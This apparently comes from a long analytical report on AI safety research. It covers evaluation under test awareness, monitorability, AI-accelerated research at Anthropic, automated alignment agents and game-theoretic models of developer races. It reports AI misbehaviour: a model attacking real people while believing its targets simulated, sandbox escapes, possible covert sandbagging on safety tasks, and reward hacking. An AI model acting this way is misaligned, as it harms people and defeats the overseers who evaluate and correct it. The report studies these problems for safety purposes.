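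Suspecting a test can also make a model's behaviour worse. In the break-ins, the models treated real systems as part of an exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the UK test in simulation and found that Mythos 5 often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Test awareness may therefore bias misbehaviour rates in either direction, because a model may behave better than usual if it believes someone is judging its conduct, but worse if it believes nothing around it is real.

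### Checks on a low rate

The most direct check is to change what the model believes about its situation and see whether its behaviour changes, as peralice did. cheema criticizes Anthropic for offering almost no estimate of how test awareness changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour, even though it reports how often the model is aware of a test. If a developer published misbehaviour rates both with and without suspicion of a test, outsiders could judge how far to trust its results. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among the limitations of its assessment that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes.

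Testers can also make their tests more realistic, but this takes more work because inconsistent data or unrealistic responses from tools can reveal a test. The work will probably increase as models get better at noticing such details. OpenAI, which says that its newer models often recognize tests, supplements fixed tests with monitoring during training and internal use and with AI agents that search for misbehaviour, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). Tools that read a model's internal activity can reveal suspicion that the model doesn't express, but they are still unreliable.

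Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to treat misbehaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even if the model reasons that it is in a simulation. The UK incident supports this, since Mythos 5 reasoned this way while targeting real people. Good behaviour is weaker evidence, because a model might behave well only for the test.

Studying AI models in real use avoids the problem of artificial tests, but nobody has a complete record of how they behave there. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 incidents that users reported in public posts. A language model classed 121 of them, or 3.4 percent, as severe. The project hasn't verified the reports, and they don't show how many tasks went well, so nobody can calculate a misbehaviour rate from them. They are more useful for finding kinds of misbehaviour that tests leave out.

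Developers can collect much better evidence by having a second model monitor their own agents' actions and written reasoning. But Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) find in AISI's technical report *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. Mills (2026) suggests in *AI models are becoming unknowable* that models may be getting safer and harder to monitor at the same time.

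Those two trends can cancel out. Suppose an agent misbehaves in 10 percent of risky situations and a monitor catches nine cases in ten, so 1 percent of situations end in uncaught misbehaviour. If the next model misbehaves in only 3 percent of risky situations but the monitor catches just half the cases, the uncaught share rises to 1.5 percent. The developer would see detected cases fall from 9 to 1.5 percent of situations and could easily conclude that its safety work was succeeding.

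## AI labour in capability research and in safety research

Counts of staff and budgets leave out AI agents, a growing part of the research workforce. These agents now write code, run experiments and try out ideas inside the companies that build them. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, describes how the company is delegating more and more of its AI development to its own models. If that labour speeds up capability research more than safety research, safety can fall behind even with no change in staff or budgets.

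### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best outside evidence on capability research comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff held some fifteen interviews with Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use.

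The results appeared in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the evidence that METR could publish comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main estimates:

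| Way of measuring | Speed compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| AECI scores of Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same scores under other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 also plausible |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

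It is also hard to tell a steeper trend from a single jump. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user redrew METR's graph and found that the scores fit quite well with a jump at the first Mythos model, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate. A steeper trend keeps widening any gap between capability and safety, unlike a one-time jump from moving to a larger model.

METR guesses that AI causes about 80 percent of the current speed-up. If Anthropic's rate of progress has doubled, it would be 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the speed-up, but thinks other factors probably contributed in late 2025. It found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training.

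Anthropic reports that AI leads 26 percent of its research and development. If AI did that share instantly while people did the rest at their old speed, the whole job would take 74 percent as long, a speed-up of only 1.35 times. For progress to double, AI must also make people much faster at the work they still lead.

### What half a person-year of evaluation achieved

METR's effort comes to about half a person-year. At FAR.AI's price of $320,000 per researcher per year, that would cost about $170,000. Anthropic spends more than that on compute in three minutes at its third-quarter rate.

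Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that many people now expect advanced AI sooner. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

Reviewers with access to Anthropic's private documents could see a more specific estimate of how much AI was speeding up its research than the public could. In August, Anthropic told the public that the speedup was significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same report put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was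 low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR agreed with the conclusion, partly because of its own tests, but judged Anthropic's evidence inadequate. Among other problems, Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". METR expected the company to revise its report.

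METR's biggest problem in the autumn was redaction, which more staff would not have solved. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment on the central question. Midway through the work, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety, so METR could not verify Anthropic's published figure of 6 percent for safety.

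METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR also acknowledges that it could lose access in future if it criticizes redactions. Mowshowitz endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, a step that would not depend on the company's goodwill.

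### How much extra labour a doubling implies

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra argues that AI must be speeding up Anthropic's researchers by far more than a factor of two. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

Her argument treats a model's capability as the product of training compute and software efficiency, so their growth rates add up:

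$$g_{\text{capability}} = g_{\text{software}} + g_{\text{compute}}$$

If capability growth doubles and compute growth stays the same, software has to supply all of the increase:

$$\frac{\text{new } g_{\text{software}}}{\text{old } g_{\text{software}}} = 2 + \frac{g_{\text{compute}}}{\text{old } g_{\text{software}}}$$

Software progress must now be 2.5 times as fast as before if software used to improve twice as fast as compute grew, or three times as fast if the two used to grow at the same rate. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and how much AI contributed to it.

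Software progress also depends on compute for experiments. Cotra assumes that compute and labour matter about equally, which gives square-root returns to labour, so a speed-up of 2 to 3 times takes 4 to 9 times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so AI has to supply more and more labour to maintain the new pace. Cotra guesses that the present labour multiple is about 10, with wide uncertainty, and Anthropic's staff informally report about 12.

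Ten times the labour here means that each researcher does ten days of work in a day, which is more valuable than a team of ten people who have to coordinate. A comparison of headcounts would not show this speed-up, and Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have achieved it by hiring more people, however many.

Greenblatt was much more sceptical earlier in 2026, when Anthropic seemed to claim that its staff had become four times as productive. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, he guessed that AI was having the same effect as making everyone work about 1.55 times as fast. With square-root returns, that would make software progress only 1.24 times as fast. He asked for a third party to survey or interview Anthropic's employees, and METR has since done the interviews. Its result suggests that his estimate is now too low, but his doubts about staff's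 estimates of their own productivity also apply to the figure of 12. METR warned in May that people find such survey questions hard to answer accurately.

The speed-up may also reinforce itself. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Tom Davidson divides the process into three stages: more capable models supply more research labour, the labour adds to total research effort, and the effort produces more capable models. He now thinks the first stage is much stronger than he used to. He has changed his mind less about the second, because a shortage of compute for experiments could still cap the speed-up at several times today's pace. Cotra notes that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, while Davidson thinks the outcome is still uncertain.

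Safety researchers can benefit from the same AI models as capability researchers, but their results don't speed up further research in the same way. A better method for detecting deception doesn't make a safety team's AI assistants more capable, although it may let the team trust them with more of the work.

### Evidence from OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's evidence concerns pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. If $p_i$ is the probability that the model gave to the word or part of a word that actually came next, the average loss over $N$ of them is

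$$\ell = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i$$

Perplexity, another common measure, is $e^{\ell}$, and lower values of both $\ell$ and perplexity are better. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) and argued that tracking it is key to understanding how AI advances.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) compares the loss of 13 models, from GPT-3.5 onwards, on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

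AI labour may not have caused the break. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), another LessWrong user points out that it coincides with a model called Spud, which OpenAI's Greg Brockman described as two years of research coming to fruition together. Before that, OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining. On this account, OpenAI fixed the problem, applied two years of ordinary human research at once and then trained on compute it had been unable to use.

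At the new rate, the fall from February to mid-November comes to about 0.12, which would have taken more than five years at the old rate. Two years of delayed progress at the old rate would explain only 0.044 of it. But the old rate may understate what OpenAI's researchers had learned, because their larger training runs had failed, and the extra compute would account for some of the rest. The record shows that pretraining sped up, but not how much AI contributed.

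Loss is also an incomplete measure of capability. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's loss curve and stressed that loss leaves this stage out. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two capability indices do not show the break in trend seen in OpenAI's loss. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use extra output when working on a problem.

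Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress in October, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. Even if the other 12 percent took no time, the work would go only 1.14 times as fast. The company's capability index had risen steadily, and the company attributed one above-trend model to more compute and organizational investment.

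Less than two months later, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains, The News International reported. The two statements may refer to different periods or different kinds of progress. Either way, Anthropic's doubling can't be taken as typical of the industry.

### AI agents that do alignment research

Anthropic argues that as AI begins to build itself, automating alignment research becomes more important "to let safety research keep pace". It has published two experiments on how well such automation works.

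The first, in April 2026, used weak-to-strong training, in which a strong model learns from a weaker one's judgments. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked AI agents to find better ways to do this. The weak teacher was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and the student had 4 billion. Two human researchers first spent seven days on four of the most promising known methods and recovered 23 percent of the gap between the teacher's performance and the student's full ability.

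Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then took over. According to The Decoder, each had its own work environment, a deliberately vague starting direction, and access to a shared forum and a server that scored its attempts. After five days and 800 hours of combined work, they had recovered 97 percent of the gap. Anthropic puts the cost at about $18,000, or $22 per hour of agent work.

Two people working eight hours a day for a week would put in 112 hours, which would also cost about $18,000 at FAR.AI's price. The agents therefore achieved about four times as much for the same money. The comparison slightly overstates the agents' advantage, because people had chosen the problem and built the scoring system, and the agents could submit repeated attempts to the server.

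The result did not carry over to a commercial model. *Claude AARs Beat Humans on Alignment, Fail in Production* reports that the agents' method improved a production version of Claude Sonnet by only 0.5 points, which was not statistically significant. The method was apparently specific to two small Qwen models and one way of scoring them. A developer that looked only at the 97 percent would have thought the problem was nearly solved.

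In August, Anthropic described a broader experiment in which Claude, working on its own, trained models to reduce ten common alignment failures, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), without making the models less capable. Claude's best method outperformed ideas from experienced researchers, and it still worked in an automated audit with longer conversations and on a model 4.5 times as large.

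This is better evidence, because the audit differed from the benchmarks on which Claude had tested its ideas. But a factor of 4.5 is a modest step, and existing tests could already measure the failures in the experiment. Anthropic calls measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging".

### Whether the agents do their best

A safety team that relies on AI labour also has to worry that a model may sandbag, or deliberately perform worse than it can. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, it conceded in the system card that if the model sandbagged covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it". Transformer reported that Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, was "very worried" that Astra was sandbagging on safety-related tasks it didn't like.

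Williams was voicing a suspicion, and a model can do badly at safety research without being unwilling to do it. The work may be harder, or the model's training may have included fewer examples of it. More practice could fix a lack of skill, but it might only teach an unwilling model to hide its reluctance.

An AI agent that deliberately underperforms would also do more damage in safety research than in capability research. If it writes slow training code, the next benchmark may reveal the problem. But if it proposes a weak test for deception, the test may find none, and the company would then overestimate its safety range.

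### Which side gains more from AI labour

The strongest reason to expect capability research to gain more from AI labour is that its results are easier to check. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt tentatively estimated that, as of March 1, public models could complete half of a set of easily checked programming tasks that would each take a person between a month and several years. The tasks they could complete 90 percent of the time were much shorter. An agent that gets a clear score can try hundreds of approaches and keep the best, which makes up for many failures.

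Much capability research has such scores, since researchers can measure whether a change to a training method lowers the loss. METR's doubling estimate also concerns well-specified tasks. Safety research often has no known correct answers to check results against, and when researchers do give agents a score, as in April, the agents may improve it without solving the underlying problem.

Some safety work has a clear score, such as building a faster monitor or a more accurate probe, and some capability work lacks one, such as choosing what kind of model to build next. AI labour would therefore speed up safety research unevenly. Teams would soon have many more monitors and probes, but about as much insight as before into whether a very capable model shares its developers' aims.

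The best reason to expect safety research to gain more from AI labour than capability research does is that it has so few people. Wen and colleagues write that human researchers are the bottleneck in alignment, with "far more exciting research directions than researchers to work on them". At $22 an hour, the $351 million that Coefficient Giving committed to the field in 2025 would buy 16 million agent-hours, or about 8,000 people working full time for a year, compared with the roughly 600 people the census found in technical safety research.

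Someone still has to choose the problems and check the results, and there were already too few experienced researchers to supervise junior staff. Eight thousand AI agents with the skills of a junior researcher could make that shortage worse. They would help most if agents could also do the supervising, but how far one model can safely oversee another remains an open question.

How companies divide AI labour may matter more than which field it suits. Suppose capability research has 16 units of labour and safety research has one, both with square-root returns:

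| How a company uses its AI labour | Capability output | Safety output |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplies each side's labour by four | 2 times as much | 2 times as much |
| Adds 15 units to each side | 1.4 times as much | 4 times as much |

The first row keeps the old imbalance, and the second nearly triples safety's output relative to capability's. Cotra argued for something like the second in an interview with 80,000 Hours recorded in October 2025. She wants society to plan to redirect AI labour towards the problems AI creates as AI starts to automate AI research. Such a plan would need early warning systems and transparency rules so that people knew when to begin. METR's report provides some of that warning, but companies have a strong commercial reason to put their new labour into the next model instead.

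### A threefold and a twofold speed-up

Safety research could fall behind even with equal access to AI labour. Suppose AI multiplies the labour on both sides by nine, the top of Cotra's range for the start of a doubling. With square-root returns, capability research goes three times as fast. Gan assumes that half of safety learning depends only on calendar time. That half stays at its old speed while the other half triples in speed, so safety research as a whole goes twice as fast.

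Before the speed-up, let capability research advance the frontier by one step a year while safety research produces one unit of work. Afterwards the frontier advances three steps a year and safety research produces two units. The effect depends on how much safety work each step needs:

| Safety work needed per step | Yearly change in safety's lead before | Yearly change afterwards |
|---|---|---|
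| 0.5 units | Gains 1 step | Gains 1 step |
| 0.67 units | Gains 0.5 steps | No change |
| 1 unit | No change | Loses 1 step |
| 1.5 units | Loses 0.33 steps | Loses 1.67 steps |

If each capability step needs a full unit of safety research, and the two sides used to advance at the same pace, safety research would fall behind if capability now advanced a step every four months while making each step safe took six. A two-step safety lead would be gone in two years. During that time, a safety team could truthfully report that it was working twice as fast as before.

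Sandbagging would shorten this further. If the agents did only half as much useful work on safety as on capabilities, safety research would go about 1.56 times as fast instead of twice as fast, and the same lead would last less than 17 months.

The company could restore the balance by stretching each step from four months to six, or by moving resources to safety. If it had been giving safety 6 percent of its research labour and compute, it would have to raise that to about 10 percent, assuming that doubling both doubles the output of the part of safety research that doesn't depend on calendar time.

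Nobody knows whether the real figures are similar. METR's estimate of a doubling covers capability progress at one company, and no comparable estimate exists for safety research at any company. A team like METR's could produce one by having safety researchers repeat a few typical projects with and without current AI tools, then checking whether the results also hold on a larger model.

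## Competition between companies and their spending on safety

An AI company whose safety research is falling behind could give that research more compute or spend longer on each new model. Either choice slows the company's capability research and may let a rival get ahead. Several researchers have built mathematical models of such races to work out how much developers compromise on safety and when they would slow down together. Others argue that competition can also raise spending on safety, because customers and job candidates prefer a careful company.

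### A race that rewards cutting corners

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) imagine $n$ teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability $c$, a random number between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 and 1. The team with the highest $c - s$ wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability $s$. Otherwise it causes a disaster that leaves every team with nothing.

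A safe win is worth 1 to the winning team and $1 - e$ to every other team. The number $e$, called enmity, measures how bad a team considers a rival's success compared with a disaster. At $e = 1$, a team considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included, and all of them choose the same $s$. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount $\varepsilon$, its chance of winning rises by $\varepsilon/\mu$. Winning instead of losing is worth $se$, so the cut gains it $\varepsilon se/\mu$. But the team would have won $1/n$ of the time anyway, and those wins are now less safe, which costs it $\varepsilon/n$. The gain and the cost balance at

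$$s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. Above that level, every cut by one team gives the others a reason to cut too.

The table shows the chance of disaster when $\mu = 1$. At this value, dropping all safety precautions can make up for the largest possible difference in capability.

| Enmity | Teams | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
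|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In this model, the risk of disaster rises with the number of teams, the enmity between them and, more surprisingly, their knowledge of each other's capabilities. When all capabilities are public, the winner's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by the enmity, $e$. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the winner accepts an 80 percent chance of disaster, because anything safer would let the second team overtake it.

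*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) uses the same model to study a promise by every firm to give away part of its profits if it wins. If the firms value the chosen causes as highly as their own profits, a promise to give away half of the profits halves the enmity. For two teams that know each other's capabilities, the risk in the table falls from 67 to 42 percent. The gifts that Anthropic's founders have promised are a little like this, but the founders can revoke them, and no rival has to match them.

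The race model explains why a developer with a narrow lead may neglect safety. But it assumes that safety work only slows development, and it doesn't include budgets, so it can't show what happens when every team has more to spend on both safety and capability research.

### The safety tax

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, add the budgets. A company buys compute and divides it between performance ($X_p$) and safety ($X_s$):

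$$p = B X_p^{\beta}, \qquad s = A X_s^{\alpha}\, p^{-\theta}$$

Here $p$ is the performance of the company's AI, and $s$ is the odds that the company avoids causing a disaster, so $s = 9$ means a 90 percent chance of avoiding one. $A$ and $B$ measure how productive each kind of research is, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the returns to compute. The exponent $\theta$ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance improves. A high $\theta$ means a high safety tax, the extra cost of building a safe system instead of an equally capable unsafe one.

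If a company multiplies both budgets by $c$, its odds of avoiding disaster change by a factor of $c^{\alpha - \theta\beta}$. Suppose both kinds of research have square-root returns, and the company starts with a 90 percent chance of avoiding disaster. Its compute then quadruples, as Anthropic's compute spending does each year, and it keeps the same split:

| Safety tax exponent $\theta$ | After one quadrupling | After three |
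|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 93% | 96% |
| 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 1.5 | 86% | 76% |

With a high safety tax, a company can keep its safety share constant, multiply its safety budget by 64 and still become more dangerous.

Competing companies may also change the split when compute gets cheaper. Jensen and colleagues find that for identical companies, cheaper compute lowers safety if $\theta$ is greater than $\alpha/\beta$ and raises it if $\theta$ is smaller. When returns are equal ($\alpha = \beta$), this threshold is 1. If safety research has weaker returns, say $\alpha = 0.25$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the threshold drops to 0.5 and cheaper compute is more likely to lower safety.

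Nobody has measured $\theta$ for today's models. Mythos 5.2 left its weakened sandbox far less often than Mythos 5, even though it was better at hacking. If test awareness doesn't explain the improvement, this suggests a low safety tax for that one fault, but it is little evidence about hidden aims. For some products $\theta$ may be negative. Few people would buy a fast but unsafe self-driving car, for example, so better performance and better safety go together.

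In the same model, supporting the most careful company does not always improve safety. A large enough subsidy to any one company makes a disaster very unlikely, because its rivals can no longer compete and it has enough money to be careful. But a small subsidy can do harm if the company is only somewhat more worried about disasters than its rival. The rival may respond by taking less care, and the subsidized company may not be able to compensate for the added risk. Jensen and colleagues checked these claims by computer for many combinations of values but did not prove them. They also assume that companies compete for a prize of fixed size. If a company gained from better AI even without rivals, it might spend its subsidy on performance instead of safety.

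### When two companies would slow down together

In both of these models, companies choose once and can't react to each other. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets two firms change speed at any time. Its setting is very close to Carlsmith's picture of a capability frontier and a safety range. Each firm develops at a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (full speed), while a safety threshold rises at a fixed speed $g$ below 1. A disaster that would end both firms' profits is possible only when the leading firm is above the threshold. The hazard (the chance per unit of time that the disaster happens, if it hasn't already) can grow as the leading firm gets further above the threshold.

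Before any disaster, firm $i$ with capability $A_i$ and a rival at $A_j$ earns profits at the rate

$$e^{\alpha A_i - \beta A_j}, \qquad \alpha > \beta > 0$$

Its own progress raises its profits, and its rival's progress lowers them by less. (These exponents are unrelated to those of Jensen and colleagues.) The firms can race at full speed or pace, which means advancing together along the safety threshold. What they do depends on the effective hazard, a single constant rate that makes racing from the threshold as costly as the actual hazard does:

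| Effective hazard | What self-interested firms can sustain |
|---|---|
| Below $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$ | Racing, but not permanent pacing |
| Between the two cutoffs | Either racing or pacing |
| Above $(1-g)\alpha$ | Pacing, but not unconditional racing |

Racing is faster than pacing by $1-g$. If both firms race, each one's profits grow faster by $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$, and both are better off racing if the hazard is below that cutoff. A firm that slows down while its rival races loses more growth, $(1-g)\alpha$, because it gives up its own progress while its rival's progress keeps reducing its profits. Both firms may therefore keep racing at a hazard where both would be better off pacing.

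In one of the paper's examples, $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$ and $g = 0.5$, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, and the effective hazard is 0.9. If the firms start level at the threshold, each gets 0.40 if both pace and only 0.345 if both race. But a firm with a small lead that slows down against a rival determined to race gets 0.340, slightly less than if it kept racing. Both firms would like to pace together, but neither can bring that about by slowing down alone. This is probably the best available explanation for why an imbalance can persist when every company dislikes it.

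A moderate danger may be worse than a severe one, because firms will hold back from a severe one even without an agreement. Even a low hazard adds up if the race never ends. These conclusions assume that the firms know the hazard and agree on it. Real developers disagree about the danger, and one that thinks it is small will race when the others would go more slowly.

Faster safety progress favours pacing, because a firm that waits for safety gives up less growth. If the hazard is the same at every distance above the threshold, raising $g$ from 0.5 to 0.75 halves the cutoffs to 0.25 and 0.5, and firms facing a hazard of 0.9 would no longer race unconditionally. So safety research can discourage racing as well as make each model safer. But if the hazard starts at zero and grows in proportion to the distance, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances at almost full speed. Pacing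 also becomes harder to start once the frontier is far above the threshold, since the leader would have to wait a long time for safety to catch up.

Secrecy also makes pacing harder. If each firm sees its rival's progress only when the rival deploys a model, after a lag $L$, a firm that secretly speeds up gains a lead of $L(1-g)$ before its rival can respond. With $g = 0.5$ and a six-month lag, that lead equals three months of full-speed research. When the hazard is between the cutoffs, pacing may hold only if the lag is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the lag.

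Armstrong and colleagues found that information makes a race more dangerous, but the two results don't really conflict. In their 2013 model, each team makes only one choice and can use information only to learn how close its rivals are. Firms that can respond to each other can also use information to check that a rival is still holding back. AI companies today are closer to this second case.

Information can still do harm if firms don't trust each other. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that can stop for good but can't be sure that a rival would ever do so. If trust is low enough, both race until disaster strikes. At intermediate levels of trust, faster detection can at first make things worse, because each firm loses little by waiting for proof that the other has stopped before stopping itself.

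The firms in both papers don't pay for safety research. The threshold rises by itself, so these models explain the speed of capability research better than they explain small safety budgets.

### Gan's racing model

Gan's numbers on safety research, cited several times already, come from a model of a single developer. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, puts three such developers in competition. It has three main equations:

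$$\dot F = \phi(F)\,(xK)^{1/2}$$

$$\dot S = \sigma\left(\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{s/s_0}\right)$$

$$\lambda = \left[h(F) + k(F)\,\dot F\right]e^{-S}$$

The first equation gives the speed of capability research. Capability $F$ rises from 0, when AI automates machine-learning engineering, to 1, when AI outperforms top experts in every field. A company's total compute $K$ doubles every six months, and $x$ is the share it uses for capability research. The factor $\phi(F)$ grows tenfold as $F$ rises from 0 to 1, because better models speed up research.

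The second equation gives the growth of safety knowledge $S$, where $s$ is safety's share of compute and $s_0$ is 5 percent. As before, half of the learning depends only on time. A company that raises its safety share fourfold, to 20 percent, doubles the other half, so it learns 1.5 times as fast.

The third equation gives the hazard of catastrophe. One part, $h$, comes from having a dangerous model in use and builds up month by month. The other part, $k\dot F$, comes from moving to a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. Safety knowledge reduces both parts. A year of learning at a 5 percent share cuts the hazard at every later level of capability to 36 percent of what it would have been, and a year at 20 percent cuts it to about 21 percent.

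Delay therefore has a benefit and a cost. It gives safety research more time before each step, but a company also spends longer exposed to the models it already has. Gan calls the net reduction in total hazard from one more month the value of a month, $V$. A company keeps slowing down as long as $V$ exceeds a hurdle, which depends on whether it is racing:

$$\text{common rule: } V = r \qquad\qquad \text{racing: } V = Nr + \kappa(N-1)\pi$$

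$N$ is the number of companies and $r$ is the discount rate, 0.25 percent a month. The prize for commercial leadership is a share $\pi$, set at half, of the industry's future value. The contest sensitivity $\kappa$ measures how much a head start helps a company win the prize. At the value Gan uses, a one-year lead multiplies a company's odds against a rival by 2.5.

If one rule sets the pace for all three companies, they accept another month of delay whenever it lowers total hazard by at least 0.25 percentage points. Racing companies need a reduction of 8.3 points, 33 times as much. Two forces raise the hurdle:

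- The hazard externality adds 0.5 points. Each company counts only a third of the danger that its speed creates, since the rest falls on its rivals.
- The contest for first place adds 7.5 points. A company that speeds up takes winning chances from the others, although the prize for the industry as a whole stays the same.

The table shows what the forces do separately and together. In every row, safety gets 5 percent of compute and customers get whatever research doesn't use.

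| Forces at work | Capability research's share of compute | Length of the takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both (racing) | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Contest only | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Hazard externality only | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Neither (common rule) | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The contest's share of the 69-point gap between racing and the common rule depends on whether the contest or the hazard externality is removed first. Removing the contest first closes 63 points, or 91 percent of the gap. Removing the hazard externality first leaves 27 points for the contest, or 39 percent. The average of the two shares is 65 percent. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A company that counts only a third of the danger will take three times as much of it for the same chance at the prize.

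More companies make the race worse. In the model, two companies would each put 11 percent of their compute into capability research, and four would each put in 95 percent, the most the model allows. If companies published every capability finding immediately, they would slow to the pace of the common rule, because each company's research would advance everyone's frontier and nobody could get ahead. In practice, open-source releases come late and leave much out, and foreign rivals can use them too.

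In Gan's model, better safety methods also lead companies to go faster. If companies learned 25 percent more from each month of safety research, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 percent at the old speed. But they would raise capability research from 50 to 61 percent of compute, leaving the risk at 66 percent. Safety research would still help, but the extra speed would cancel about a quarter of the gain. Fudenberg and Koh find the opposite effect because their firms can wait at a threshold where the danger is zero, and faster safety progress reduces what they lose by waiting. In Gan's model, some danger always remains, and companies weigh it against the prize.

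### What drives the 18 and the 69 months

The figures in Gan's racing row are inputs. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan assumes the 50 percent research share. The contest sensitivity is the value that makes companies choose that share. The model therefore shows how strong the contest for first place would have to be for self-interested companies to race that fast, but it isn't evidence that the contest is strong.

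These results depend heavily on the level of danger. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75 percent, a common rule lowers it to 3.8 percent, so coordination removes 21 percentage points of risk instead of 69. The average share attributed to the contest falls to 44 percent, which makes the hazard externality the larger cause. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12 percent, the race can be explained without the contest.

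The 69-month figure depends even more on how safety research works in the model. Capability research gets much faster during the takeoff, because compute grows eightfold in 18 months and better models make research ten times as productive. At a constant share of compute, the pace of capability research rises about 28-fold, while safety learning doesn't speed up. This assumption builds part of the imbalance into the model, and will look too pessimistic if AI agents become good at safety research. If safety research were twice as productive throughout, the common rule would stretch the takeoff to only about 40 months. If there were no safety learning, nobody would gain by waiting, and even a common rule would not slow the companies down.

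The common rule also relies on growth in compute. At 0.06 percent, companies almost stop capability research and wait for more chips. If their compute doubles every six months, it grows about 2,900-fold in 69 months, which looks implausible given how much of the world's supply the largest developers already use.

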